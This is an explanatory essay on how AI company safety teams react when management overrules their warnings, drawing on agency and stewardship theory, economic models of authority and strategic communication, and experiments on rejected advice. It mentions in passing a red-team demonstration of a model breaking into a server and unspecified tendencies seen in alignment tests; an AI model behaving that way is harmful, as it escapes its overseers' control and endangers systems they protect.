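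The outcome would have been different if the executive had given a reason, at least one the team could check. If she had answered the first warning by showing that another server already kept copies of the logs, the team would have learned almost nothing from her refusal about whether she trusted them.

### What each theory predicts

Suppose management keeps overruling a team but leaves its pay, duties and supervision alone. An agency theorist would ask what the team gains from a warning. They would expect fewer warnings if writing them takes effort, annoys people and changes nothing, but more if the team expects blame after an accident and wants insurance against it. A stewardship theorist would expect the team to keep warning for a time, even against its own interests, because it cares what happens, and then to withdraw once it decided that management didn't trust it.

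Both theories can therefore explain a team that falls silent, so silence alone is poor evidence for either. Their predictions differ more when management responds with closer supervision. Agency theory predicts that the reports will improve because the team can no longer bluff or slack, whereas stewardship theory predicts that the team will do what its supervisors can check and volunteer less of everything else.

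Agents and stewards also respond differently to explanations. An agent uses the reason for a refusal mainly to judge which warnings will succeed next time. A steward can use it that way too, but she also sees the explanation as a sign that her judgement counts, so she may keep raising warnings even after several have been properly heard and overruled. Obermann, Velte and colleagues (2020), in *Mutualistic symbiosis?*, reviewed research on both kinds of behaviour and concluded that which theory fits depends on shared goals and on how fair people perceive the procedure and the result to be. They present their conclusions as six hypotheses for others to test, so this account of why the manner of a refusal matters is an informed guess.

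### Whom do safety staff serve?

So far management has been the principal, since it employs the team and makes the decisions. But management is also an agent, because it answers to the board, and many safety staff would say they work for the company's mission or for the public.

Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal on unreadable models with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive. An executive who thinks safety staff serve management could see that conversation as going over her head. If they serve the company, though, a loyal employee might well go to the board. Eisenhardt describes boards as information systems that let shareholders learn what executives are doing, and a safety team could likewise inform the board. When management overrules the team without telling the board, it is acting as the board's agent and setting aside evidence that its principal may want to see.

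Jensen and Meckling would object to the idea of serving the company. They call the firm a legal fiction, a focus for contracts between individuals, and warn against treating it as a person with intentions. On this view a mission can't be anyone's principal, because it can't give instructions or judge the work. A researcher who claims to serve it has chosen which people to answer to, and perhaps answers only to himself. Nor can the public be his principal, because it didn't appoint him and can't dismiss him. Executives are right to be wary of anyone who treats his own judgement as humanity's. The objection is weaker when the company has published a rule, such as OpenAI's against releasing a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable, because anyone who holds executives to that rule is asking them to keep their own commitment.

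Stewardship theory has a deeper problem, because the four-outcome model does not account for two stewards with different purposes. Krzeminska and Zeyen note that conflicts can arise in nonprofits with workers who care more about their clients than about the organisation's mission, although neither they nor the workers who put the mission first are selfish. Similarly, at an AI company, a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe and an executive who wants to keep the company ahead of less careful rivals may each be a steward of what they think the company is for. Both belong in the top left of the table, yet they could clash over every release.

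An executive who sees a safety team repeatedly oppose her, at some cost to the company, may reasonably conclude that the team is pursuing its own agenda, though it may be doing what a loyal steward would do. Martin and Butler argued in *Agent and stewardship behavior* for a questionnaire-style measure to distinguish agents from stewards. For safety staff, such a measure would also have to identify whose interests they serve as stewards.

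### How well do the theories survive testing?

The studies that follow mostly examined executives, other employees of ordinary companies, or people in laboratory experiments, and none involved a safety team.

Agency theory has reasonable support in the business settings it was designed for. Eisenhardt's review includes Kosnik's study of 110 large American companies that faced greenmail, in which an investor threatens a takeover so that the company will buy back his shares at a premium. The boards that resisted had a higher proportion of outside directors, as agency theorists would expect. Anderson's study, which is closer to safety work, found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives paid by results, when results were hard to measure. Donaldson and Davis, however, tested whether separating the posts of chair and chief executive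 helped shareholders, and found some support for stewardship theory but none for agency theory.

*An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory* (Davis, Frankforter and colleagues, 2007) tested the 1997 model by surveying chief executives and directors at 100 listed American companies and matching the answers from each company. Three variables predicted whether the chief executive behaved like a steward. Surveying directors too is a strength, since executives would presumably like to think of themselves as stewards. But the survey did not follow a steward through a series of refusals, which is where the betrayal in the model would appear.

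The best evidence on supervision comes from an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). Before an agent chose how much to do, a principal could either set a minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw the decision as a sign of distrust.

Control did not always leave the principal worse off, because a high enough minimum can make up for lost goodwill. Suppose an agent would contribute 20 if left alone and 10 if the principal demanded at least 5. The principal gets 10 less by making the demand. If the principal demanded at least 30, the agent would have to contribute 30 however much he resented it. This suggests that light supervision may be the worst choice for managers, since it signals distrust without securing much. But a principal can set a minimum only for work that can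 be counted, such as a safety team running 200 tests. Management can't require the team to mention an odd result that no test was designed to find.

The experiment is also about control rather than overruling, so it applies better to the executive's decision to put a product manager in the team's tests than to her refusals. A team may accept refusals calmly but resent supervision, or the reverse.

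A company can combine the two theories. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (2017) used answers from chief executives, relatives and other employees at 77 firms to study whether both kinds of governance operate in the same firm. *Stewardship theory* (2017) argues that boards should be accountable even if their directors are loyal and professional. The same would hold for a safety team. Management can trust the team's motives and still ask to see its data, because honest people make mistakes.

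Too much trust is also risky. Krzeminska and Zeyen cite earlier work suggesting that stewardship can lead to groupthink and to escalating commitment, in which people persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it. Safety staff who identify strongly with their company might come to share its confidence in a model they should doubt.

The most serious criticism of stewardship theory is that it assumes the trust it should explain. Krzeminska and Zeyen, who are sympathetic to the theory, describe the two parties' goals as aligned from the outset, and they call the evidence that stewardship improves performance far from conclusive. Torfing and Bentzen (2020), in *Does Stewardship Theory Provide a Viable Alternative to Control-Fixated Performance Management?*, note that trust-based management of public employees also lacks empirical validation. Krzeminska and Zeyen do cite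 one study, by Toivonen and Toivonen, in which people lost trust, stopped acting as stewards and performed worse. The example follows the same pattern, which agency theorists would have trouble explaining if the incentives had stayed the same. But the study does little to explain how trust begins or returns.

When an executive who regrets overruling her safety team says that she trusts it, the team has little reason to believe her, because a distrustful executive could easily say the same. Accepting an expensive warning is more convincing, but one may not be enough. In the example, a trusting management accepts 7 warnings in 10 and a distrustful one accepts 2 in 10. After the three refusals, a single acceptance would raise the team's confidence that management trusts it from 32 to 62 per cent, which is still below the two-thirds it needs before it stops protecting itself.

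## Why might overruling reduce what a safety team finds and reports?

A team that no longer trusts management can keep running its tests, and an outsider might notice no difference. But the team may look less hard for faults, stop relying on management's promises, and write its reports to sway management. Economists have modeled each of these changes, though for firms and advisers in general. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, except for the results of the laboratory experiment at the end, which are real data.

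### Effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and they want roughly the same things, she does better to accept his proposal, which gives him real authority. The more she finds out for herself, the more often she replaces his choice with her own. He then gains less from investigating, so he investigates less.

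Suppose a new model has one serious fault. An investigator chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that he finds the fault. The effort costs him e²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the last. Management acts on his warning with probability q. A warning that management acts on is worth b to him, and one it rejects is worth nothing. His expected gain is

eqb − e²/2.

The subordinate's marginal benefit from effort is qb and his marginal disutility is e, so he stops where e = qb. Aghion and Tirole's condition is (1 − E)b = g′(e), where E is the probability that the boss learns enough to overrule him and g′(e) is the marginal disutility of effort. The simple version replaces 1 − E with q and assumes that g(e) = e²/2.

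Let b be 1. If q is 0.8, the investigator finds the fault with probability 0.8, and the chance that he finds it and management acts on it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If q falls to 0.2, he puts in less effort, so his chance of finding the fault also falls to 0.2 and the combined chance drops to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Management is now a quarter as likely to accept a warning, but the fault is a sixteenth as likely to be fixed. If he had kept working as hard as before, the combined chance would have been 0.16.

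With 100 such faults, the team at the first company finds 80, and management acts on 64 and rejects 16. The team at the second finds 20, and management acts on 4 and rejects 16. Someone who counted only rejected warnings would think the two companies equally receptive, though 80 faults have gone unnoticed at the second. Aghion and Tirole likewise say that anyone who measures authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for proposals that subordinates never made because they knew the proposals would fail.

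In models of monitoring, closer checks by management make people behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. But nobody can specify a safety team's findings in advance, and if an executive redoes the team's judgement of what the results mean, the team has less reason to form its own.

Aghion and Tirole's assumption that a boss approves proposals she hasn't had time to look into fits safety work badly. In their model, urgency therefore gives subordinates more real authority, but executives at OpenAI gave urgency as their reason for refusing the two employees who wanted better monitoring. An ordinary project needs the boss's approval to go ahead, whereas a safety team usually proposes stopping something that will otherwise go ahead, so an executive who never opens the report has in effect rejected it. In safety work, better-informed managers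 might well act on more warnings, and the team would then work harder.

Overruling can also make a team hold back what it already knows. In an extension of the model, the subordinate has early information that would make the boss's own investigation easier. If he shares it, she will make the choice herself more often. Suppose her choice gives him, on average, a fraction β of the benefit he gets from his own. He then shares the information only when β is greater than e, his chance of settling the question himself. A team with an 80 per cent chance of settling a question, which expects management's answer to be worth half as much as its own, therefore keeps its first suspicions quiet. If overruling reduces the team's effort until that chance is only 20 per cent, the team has little influence left to protect and would share again. But this assumes that its opinion of management's choices hasn't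 also fallen, which it probably has after several refusals.

### Would committed staff not work harder?

A researcher who cares about the danger itself might work harder after a refusal, but only if she believes that better evidence would change management's mind. In the model, caring more is not enough. Raising b from 0.5 to 1 doubles effort at any q, but a fall in q from 0.8 to 0.2 still cuts effort by three-quarters.

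Suppose the team has a suspicious test result and can try to turn it into a demonstration that anyone could watch. The team succeeds with probability e, at the same cost as before. By trying, it stands to gain the difference between management's response to a demonstration and its response to the weak result. When b is 1, the team's effort equals that difference.

| Management (illustrative) | Chance it acts on a weak result | Chance it acts on a demonstration | Team's effort |
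|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Demands proof | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The team works hardest for the management that demands proof, even though that management rejects nine weak results in ten, and it hardly checks its findings for a management that accepts nearly everything. Refusals destroy effort when they don't depend on the evidence. Because the right to overrule also discourages careless warnings, a company that gave it up entirely might get more warnings of lower quality.

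Demanding proof still leaves more real dangers unaddressed. With these numbers, a real danger that begins as a weak result leads to action 59 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent under the management that accepts nearly everything. Some dangers can't be demonstrated before release no matter how hard the team tries, and the tendency an alignment researcher sees in an artificial test may be one of them.

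### Promises

Management could try to keep up the team's effort by promising to follow its advice. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that no contract can secure such a promise, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can lend authority only informally, for as long as she would rather keep the promise than break it. OpenAI gave its safety staff this kind of informal authority when it promised, after the GPT-4o update, that qualitative concerns could block a launch.

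Adapted to warnings, the condition for keeping the promise is

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (value per period with trust − value per period without).

G is what management gains today by overruling the team, after accounting for any danger it believes exists. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much management values a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. It is low if executives are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon. Suppose one overruling permanently destroys trust, and trust is worth an extra 2 per period. In today's terms, management then loses 2δ next period, 2δ² the period after, and so on, for a total of 2δ/(1 − δ).

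If management would gain 10 by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise only when δ is above about 0.83. When δ is 0.9, the future loss from breaking it is 18, which exceeds the gain. When δ is 0.6, the loss is only 3, so management breaks the promise.

At 0.9, then, management will follow a warning if it loses no more than 18 by doing so, and reject one if it would lose 19. Executives might follow a team's advice for years while the team asks for better filters and an extra week of testing. The team would discover the limit only when it asked them to give up a launch. Aghion and Tirole describe a patient boss who earns a reputation for overruling people only in matters that are important to her. Most employees would be happy with that, but it is bad for a safety team because its most serious warnings tend to be the ones management would lose most by following.

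Competition raises G, since a four-week delay hurts the company more when a rival may launch first. If competition doubles G to 20, the promise fails even at a δ of 0.9. Competition can also lower δ, if executives think that a company that loses this round won't be around for the next, or if they expect the safety staff to leave for a competitor. But an accident could also send customers to a rival, and an executive who takes that seriously will see less to gain from ignoring the team.

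Executives may also break promises that were worth keeping even by their own standards. They know how many weeks they saved by launching on time, but nobody can list the faults that a trusted team would have found, and most of the value of trust lies in finding those faults.

The team's devotion weakens management's promise. If staff work just as hard after management overrules them, management gains nothing extra by keeping their trust, so any gain from overruling them is enough reason to break the promise. If they hold back for three periods and then forgive, management loses about 4.9 at a δ of 0.9, which is too little to deter it from overruling them for a gain of 10. Yet people who are worried about a catastrophe can hardly punish management by missing faults on purpose. They depend on executives believing the warning and therefore having nothing to gain by overruling it. When executives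 don't believe it, staff have less leverage the more committed they are.

### Exaggeration and hedging

Once the team has found something, it must still decide how to describe it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different decision. It shows that in equilibrium the adviser reports only a range within which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the result stands.

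Suppose the severity of a fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Management wants to delay the release by one week for each point of severity, and the team always wants one week more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it prefers. If management believed every figure, a team that found a severity of 4 would report 5. Management would learn to subtract one, the team would start reporting 6, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

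The team can still credibly use two vague words, "minor" for a severity below 3 and "serious" for anything above it. Management responds to "minor" with a delay of 1.5 weeks and to "serious" with 6.5, the middle of each range. A team that finds a severity of exactly 3 wants a delay of four weeks, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to misreport. Management's estimate of severity is right on average, but both sides lose precision. At a severity of 9, for example, the delay is 6.5 weeks, although management would have chosen nine if it had known the severity. If the team wanted a delay at least 2.5 weeks longer than management did, management could learn nothing from the team's messages.

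Another equilibrium always exists, in which management ignores the reports, the team puts no information into them, and neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. Sobel and Crawford's model does not describe how a company could reach this equilibrium, because their adviser reports only once, to a listener whose preferences he knows. Repeated refusals are one plausible way, since they may convince the team that management wants much shorter delays than the team had thought, and an honest report is worth less when the disagreement is larger.

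The argument so far applies to claims that management can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such claims with verifiable evidence, which an adviser can withhold but not falsify. For example, a red team that shows an executive a model breaking into a server has little room to exaggerate, but it can still leave out the 50 attempts that failed.

A team that advises management repeatedly also has to think about its reputation. Suppose 30 per cent of releases have a serious fault, and the executive thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the team is honest and a 20 per cent chance that it would warn her regardless. An honest team with perfect tests would warn her about 30 per cent of releases. After a warning, her confidence in the team's honesty falls to 0.24/0.44, or about 55 per cent, even if the warning was true. An all-clear would have raised it to 100 per cent.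 The team may therefore let a minor fault pass now so that she believes it about a major one later.

When an executive doubts the safety team's competence rather than its motives, the team is tempted to stay close to what she already thinks, or to repeat last month's advice because changing it would suggest it was poorly founded. An executive who understands these incentives will discount the team's assurances of safety and its repeated advice as well as its warnings.

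### Repeating a warning or revising it

A safety team often argues about the same AI system for months while evidence accumulates, whereas most models of repeated advice give the listener a new question each time. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) uses a model and an experiment to study repeated advice on the same question. In the model, an adviser who never changes his mind may be biased, while one who does change it has admitted that his evidence is finely balanced.

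The experiment used a hidden pot that was either blue, with three blue balls and two red, or red, with three red balls and two blue. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and sent a guesser a hint about the pot's colour. Some advisers earned money when the guesser was right, while biased advisers earned money when the guesser chose a particular colour. The guesser knew the odds of facing a biased adviser but not whether hers was biased. The pot stayed the same throughout, and neither player learned its colour until the end. Similarly, an executive may not learn for a long time whether a warning was right.

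A guesser with no other information should always follow the hint, since a hint from a possibly biased adviser is still better than none. In practice, guessers followed about 75 per cent of hints. They were less likely to follow a hint if the adviser had just changed it, or the longer he had repeated it. A change reduced the likelihood by about as much as three or four more repetitions.

When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer hurt him, but reversals still did. This supports the idea that people read repetition as a sign of bias. But the evidence is weak, because only 19 guessers played that version and their games were twice as long. The researchers recruited all 262 participants through a Japanese university and did not preregister the study.

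The guessers' suspicion of reversals may have been partly justified. Unbiased human advisers gave too much weight to their latest draws, and almost 90 per cent of their hints matched the majority of the three balls they had just seen. A single red hint after four blue ones from such an adviser is weak evidence for red. Kamijo and colleagues argue that this habit does not justify the penalty for repetition, because it makes a run of identical hints better evidence.

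A safety team that management has just overruled faces a similar choice between repeating its warning and softening it. Repeating it unchanged may make the team look as if it would object to anything, while softening it may suggest the team was never sure. Bringing new evidence that executives can check for themselves would probably work better than either. In another version of the experiment, each guesser drew one ball a round for herself. She was then influenced far more by whether the hint matched her own draws so far than by whether the adviser had repeated or reversed himself. Guessers with their own draws also followed fewer of the wrong hints than guessers without them.

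This seems to support having executives look at some of the raw test results, but Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a well-informed boss discourages her subordinates from investigating. The experiment can't settle the matter because its advisers received three draws in every round without having to work for them, so they couldn't investigate less when the guesser stopped listening.

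## What do people do after their advice is rejected?

The economic models imply that a safety team would work less hard once management stopped acting on its warnings. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) came close to testing this in a series of laboratory experiments. Each participant spent 20 rounds advising a partner who seemed to be in the next room but was really a computer program. The program gave the advice about 70 per cent of the weight in its final answer for some participants and about 10 per cent for others, and it never gave a reason.

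In the first experiment, 82 people estimated the average temperatures of unnamed cities. Before each estimate they squeezed a hand exerciser, and the longer they squeezed, the more clues they got about the city. Their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, yet the advisers whose estimates the program almost ignored squeezed for about as long as the others. In the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, effort follows influence so closely that their effort would have fallen by six-sevenths.

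When Treffenstädt offered every adviser a new partner at the end, 39 per cent of the ignored advisers accepted, compared with 12 per cent of those whose partner had listened. The ignored advisers also rated their partner's fairness lower, at 3.4 out of 7 on average against 6.3. Two more experiments gave nearly the same result, and the ignored advisers kept up their effort in both. Among 126 people who had to pick the hottest of four cities, 50 per cent of the ignored advisers and 23 per cent of the others wanted to switch partners. Among 74 who estimated the share of red balls in an urn, the figures were 47 and 19 per cent.

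The advice didn't get less accurate either, but in the first experiment this is weak evidence that advisers kept up their effort. In a pilot test, people with more temperature clues had made no better estimates, so advisers could have put in less effort without losing accuracy. The urn experiment is more convincing because a larger sample of balls gives a better estimate. All three experiments were small enough to miss a modest drop in effort, but they would probably have detected a large one.

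On this evidence, the amount of testing a safety team does would be a poor guide to how it has taken a refusal, since its members might keep up their usual standard while looking for other jobs. Treffenstädt's explanation is that an unspoken rule obliges people to see through a cooperation they have begun, even when they feel their partner is breaking the rules. It is unclear whether that would hold for long in a job, because his participants knew the session would soon end, after the twentieth round, while a safety researcher's work has no such end point.

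### Lost goodwill

Treffenstädt's advisers had no earlier relationship with their partner. In Blunden, Gino and colleagues' *Seeker Beware* (2016), 316 people imagined spending several hours on a career plan for a junior colleague who had asked for help. Their willingness to keep advising him averaged 5.96 out of 7 if he followed the plan and 3.70 if he didn't.

People may overestimate how offended they would be by an imaginary colleague, so the researchers also asked 203 people to recall a real occasion when they gave advice. Willingness averaged 6.18 when the other person had followed the advice and 4.66 when they had not. Part of that gap could arise because people remember the refusals that turned out badly. After the researchers adjusted for the outcome, the closeness of the relationship and several other differences, the gap shrank from about 1.5 points to about 1.

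In the career-plan experiment, advisers withdrew mainly because they thought less of the person who had ignored them, and only slightly because they thought less of themselves. Another experiment, with 313 people, suggested that those who ignore advice underestimate the damage. An executive may therefore see an ordinary disagreement when the team has already begun to think less of her and withdraw.

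*Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019), a later article based on nine studies, found that experts reacted especially strongly when their advice was rejected. It traces the problem to a disagreement about what advice is for. Advisers think they are giving direction and so narrowing the options, while the people who ask for advice think they are gathering information and widening them. The same disagreement can arise over a release decision. An executive may regard the safety report as one of several inputs, alongside the sales forecast, and feel that she has taken it seriously by reading it, while the team that wrote it thinks it has told her what to do.

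Francesca Gino, a co-author of the article, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her four co-authors each state that she wasn't involved in collecting data for any of the eight studies listed on *Living #33*, a Many Co-Authors page that records where the article's data came from. The page also links to posted data. The co-authors' statements cover the 2019 article but not the earlier results, which also list her as an author.

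Blunden and colleagues' finding about experts conflicts with Treffenstädt's. He told some advisers that they had ranked 24th on the task and their partner 85th, and told others the reverse. The ranking made no difference to how many wanted a new partner. Even people with good reason to think their advice was worse resented a partner who ignored it. But a made-up ranking on an unfamiliar task is a weak substitute for real expertise, and in the first experiment the better-ranked advisers still didn't believe they were better than their partner. Safety researchers have usually spent years becoming good at their work, so Blunden and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to them.

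### Less honest advice

People whose advice is rejected may also be less honest the next time they give it. Kong's *A Little Appreciation Goes a Long Way* summarises five experiments from his work with Liuba Belkin, involving 1,788 people. In the first, 185 adults gave a partner advice, which the partner accepted or rejected. On the next task, the adviser knew which of two options would give the partner 80 raffle tickets and which would give 20, and could tell the partner truthfully or falsely which was better. Advisers whose earlier advice had been rejected were more likely to lie, even though they gained nothing by it.

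Rejection made advisers feel less valued, and they then had less desire to help. Kong rules out anger and a wish for revenge as explanations. The same pattern appeared in two later experiments in which advisers could win more tickets for themselves by lying. Kong reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to know how many honest advisers start lying after their advice is rejected.

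Safety researchers are unlikely to start inventing test results. In the raffle, an honest adviser helped only the person who had just ignored her. A safety researcher who lied about a model would endanger the public as well as annoy an executive, and she would risk her career.

She could more easily stop volunteering information, such as a doubt about her own test or a rumour of a fault from another team. The invented team in the coding-agent example did this when it left its doubts out of the third warning. Nobody could catch the team in a false statement, but the executive knew less than before.

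### Explanations and thanks

An executive who rejects a warning still has some choice about how she explains the decision. In *Voice Resilience*, King (2015) studied how specific an explanation was about the reasons for a refusal and how sensitive it was to the feelings of the person who had made the suggestion. In the study, 324 undergraduates completed two questionnaires three to five days apart, and King examined whether and how often they spoke up after a refusal.

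A sensitive explanation made students feel safer about speaking up, especially those who were less resilient, and students who felt safer spoke up more. King had also expected explanations to preserve the belief that speaking up could achieve something, but she doesn't list this effect among her main results. Getting no reply did lower that belief, which predicted later suggestions better than feeling safe did. A tactful refusal therefore seems to affect mainly the feeling of safety, the less important of the two.

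Tact alone is therefore unlikely to keep warnings coming at an AI company. King's result supports replying to every warning, because silence harms the belief that matters more. But her students had little at stake, and a few days is a short time to lose faith in an employer.

Thanking people for advice takes less effort than explaining why it was rejected. *Rejected but Not Dejected* (Bauer and Brown, 2021) tested the effect of thanks on 207 accounting students, most of whom had worked as interns. The students imagined that they were auditors on a large job and had warned a colleague that a client might be too optimistic about how many of its customers would pay. The colleague replied with either warm thanks or "Okay, got it." A few days later, the client published its accounts with the estimate unchanged. Nobody told the students that the colleague had rejected their advice, so they had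 to infer it, much like a safety team that sees a model ship on the original date.

Months later in the story, another member of the colleague's team asked for advice. Thanks slightly raised the students' willingness to help, from 7.96 to 8.77 out of 11, if the colleague belonged to their own local team, but made almost no difference if he belonged to a different team on the same audit (8.19 without thanks and 8.23 with). Bauer and Brown included no students whose advice the colleague had followed, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage the thanks repaired.

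They also looked at what the students then wrote. Being thanked had no effect on the quality of the advice, but belonging to the same team did. Students advising their own team cited more facts (an average of 2.98 against 2.33) and referred to accounting rules more often. Fewer of them recommended that the client write down more of its stock (13 per cent against 22 per cent), although that difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a safety team that feels close to the product team might argue its case more carefully while asking for less.

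A scenario experiment with 190 people and a survey of 245 pairs of leaders and employees also examined whether thanks matter. After a leader's rejection, employees had less confidence in their ability to speak up effectively and a worse relationship with the leader, and both were associated with speaking up less. Whether the leader expressed gratitude affected both the confidence and the relationship. The experiment compared a manager who flatly refused a suggestion with one who put it off until after the meeting, so it may understate how much worse refusal is than acceptance. The survey is weaker evidence of cause, because leaders may refuse more suggestions from employees they already get on badly with.

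Advisers seem unable to restore their own willingness to advise after being ignored. In another of Blunden and colleagues' early experiments, with 520 people, some of those who recalled their advice being ignored also described the situation from the other person's point of view. Others thought about whom else that person had asked, or about a time they had ignored advice themselves. After these exercises, their willingness to go on advising averaged between 4.65 and 4.92, not reliably different from the 4.64 of those who did no exercise, and well below the 6.17 of people whose advice had been followed. Asking a safety team to consider management's point of view is therefore unlikely to help much.

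The experiments on thanks covered only one refusal. By the sixth, the team may learn nothing from being thanked, or may even find it irritating. Reasons that the team can check might stay effective for longer, but none of these researchers compared thanks with reasons over a long series of refusals.

### Futility and fear

Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern or suggestion with superiors. An employee may stay silent because she fears what will happen to her, or because she expects that nothing will change. The second is called acquiescent silence. The two kinds of silence look alike to a manager but need different remedies.

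Suppose a researcher gains 10 if a fault is fixed, loses 1 in effort by writing the warning, and expects to lose 2 from reprisals. If p is the chance that management acts, she will speak up when 10p is greater than 3, so p has to be above 0.3. If the company protects her so well that she no longer fears reprisals, the threshold falls to 0.1. But if repeated refusals have convinced her that p is 0.05, she stays silent even with the protection, and only evidence that management sometimes acts on warnings can change her mind.

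King's students fit this picture, because their belief that they could have an effect predicted their suggestions better than their sense of safety did. An article from SIOP, the society for industrial and organisational psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. This is uncertain because people find it easier to admit to apathy than to fear. The two can also reinforce each other, since someone who expects no result will accept less risk.

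The published complaints about OpenAI are mostly about the futility of speaking up. The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni may since have added fear, but they can't explain any earlier silence.

When managers ask for advice and don't use it, employees can come to feel that giving it is pointless. King describes a 2012 study by de Vries, Jehn and Terwel in which employees whose managers didn't take up their ideas concluded that the managers had never meant to consider them. The researchers call this "pseudo voice", and it was associated with more conflict inside the group. King also cites interviews by Landau, published in 2009, in which employees whose ideas hadn't been acted on were less satisfied with their leader and less inclined to speak up again.

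If an executive commissions a safety review after fixing the launch date, the staff may think that she wants a review to show to others and doesn't care what is in it. She might lose less goodwill by admitting that the date won't move and asking which safeguards they could finish by then. Their answer to that question could also still make a difference.

### When refusal helps and acceptance hurts

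Rejection doesn't always discourage people. Liu (2022), in *More efforts after feeling rejected*, surveyed 247 employees in China and their supervisors three times, a month apart. Employees who made poor suggestions tended to have them turned down. They then recognised that the suggestions had been poor and became more motivated to make good ones.

This agrees with the earlier model in which a team works hardest for a management that demands proof. The effect depends on the employee coming to believe that the suggestion was weak. A red team that reported a crash it couldn't reproduce may well accept that its report was weak and go back to work. A team that is sure of its evidence is more likely to conclude that management isn't interested. Greater motivation also doesn't necessarily lead to a better suggestion, and people who have just heard that their idea was poor have an obvious reason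 to say they will try harder.

Having an idea accepted can also discourage people. Huai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Voice Endorsement by Supervisors Enhance or Constrain Voicer's Personal Initiative?*, followed 119 employees week by week and another 180 day by day. When a supervisor took up an employee's idea, the employee felt proud and afterwards showed more initiative, but also felt envied, which reduced initiative. The strength of each feeling depended partly on how supportive their co-workers were. The abstract of *Strengthening Supervisor Bonds but Impairing Coworker Relations?* (2025) similarly describes a supervisor's approval as having different effects on different relationships.

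Huai and colleagues found that acceptance has two opposing effects, so their study doesn't show that it does more harm than good. It does help explain why a safety researcher might speak up less after management accepts her warning. Accepting an ordinary suggestion means some colleagues have to change how they work, but accepting a warning may make a whole product team miss its launch, and everyone on the team knows whose report was responsible. She may be envied less than the employees in the study but resented more. Executives who watch only for the effects of rejecting warnings will miss the effects of accepting them.

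### From repeating to leaving

None of the studies above followed the same people through all five reactions: repeating a warning, reframing it with better evidence or in terms that management cares about, going over a manager's head, falling silent, and leaving. They therefore don't show that people go through these steps in that order. Most of the studies covered one or two refusals of ordinary suggestions, and the longest series of refusals was 20 rounds of guessing with a computer. No one has done a comparable study of safety warnings refused over years.

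People do repeat advice after it is rejected. OpenAI staff, for example, reportedly raised security worries for months. But the experiments show little about when people choose to repeat themselves, because Treffenstädt's advisers faced a new question in each round, and Kamijo and colleagues' advisers had to send a hint every time. The evidence that people reframe their advice is slightly better. Liu's employees wanted to make stronger suggestions after a refusal, though Liu measured their motivation and not the suggestions themselves. Kong's dishonest advisers show that changing the message doesn't always improve it.

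Going over the manager's head has the least evidence of the five responses. The advisers in these experiments had nobody else to turn to. Balesni's approach to an OpenAI board member isn't a clear example, since there is no report that management had already refused his proposal. A safety researcher usually has several people above her who could reverse a decision, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly she would give up.

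Silence is the best-supported response to having advice rejected, although much of the evidence concerns what people intended or imagined doing. Silence would probably look different in a safety team. Blunden's advisers were doing someone a favour and could decline to do another. Safety staff are paid to report, and a team that stopped reporting would soon be noticed. It is more likely to go quiet by submitting only what the procedure requires, so a manager who counts reports would see no change.

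Treffenstädt's results on leaving are consistent, but participants in a laboratory lose nothing by changing partners. In an interview for Kogod School of Business' *Why Ignoring Advice Damages Trust at Work*, Blunden said that over half of the financial advisers in one study had ended a relationship because the other person ignored their advice. These were decisions made outside a laboratory, if the advisers remembered them correctly. But a financial adviser who drops a client keeps her job and her other clients, while a safety researcher who resigns loses her salary and her access to the models. SIOP's article also links leaving to the feeling that speaking up is pointless. Some safety staff at AI companies have resigned after disagreements, but they may also have had other reasons.

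The order of the steps is doubtful too. Treffenstädt's advisers wanted to leave while they were still working as hard as ever, so silence needn't come before departure. Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 work King credits with introducing the term voice, treated speaking up and leaving as alternative responses to dissatisfaction. A researcher with other job offers may leave for a competitor right after her advice is rejected a second time, while a colleague who can't afford to move may stay silent for years. If the people who object most are also the first to go, the team will become quieter even if those who remain speak up as much as before.

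## How does management's view of the safety team change?

An executive who has read a safety team's warnings for two years will have some idea of how often they are right. Even a good team's warnings may be mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 launches in 100 have a serious fault, and the team flags 90 per cent of the faulty launches and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Over 100 launches, it gives 4.5 correct warnings and 19 false alarms. Only about 19 per cent of its warnings are right, so an executive who expects the next one to be a false alarm will usually be correct.

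She should often heed the warning anyway. If a delay costs C and always removes a fault that would do harm H, delaying is worthwhile when 0.19H is greater than C, which means the harm has to be more than about five times the cost. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework begin at hundreds of billions of dollars, so on these figures hardly any delay would be too expensive. If a delay removes the fault only half the time, the harm has to be more than ten times the cost. An executive who counts only the company's losses will leave out most of the harm.

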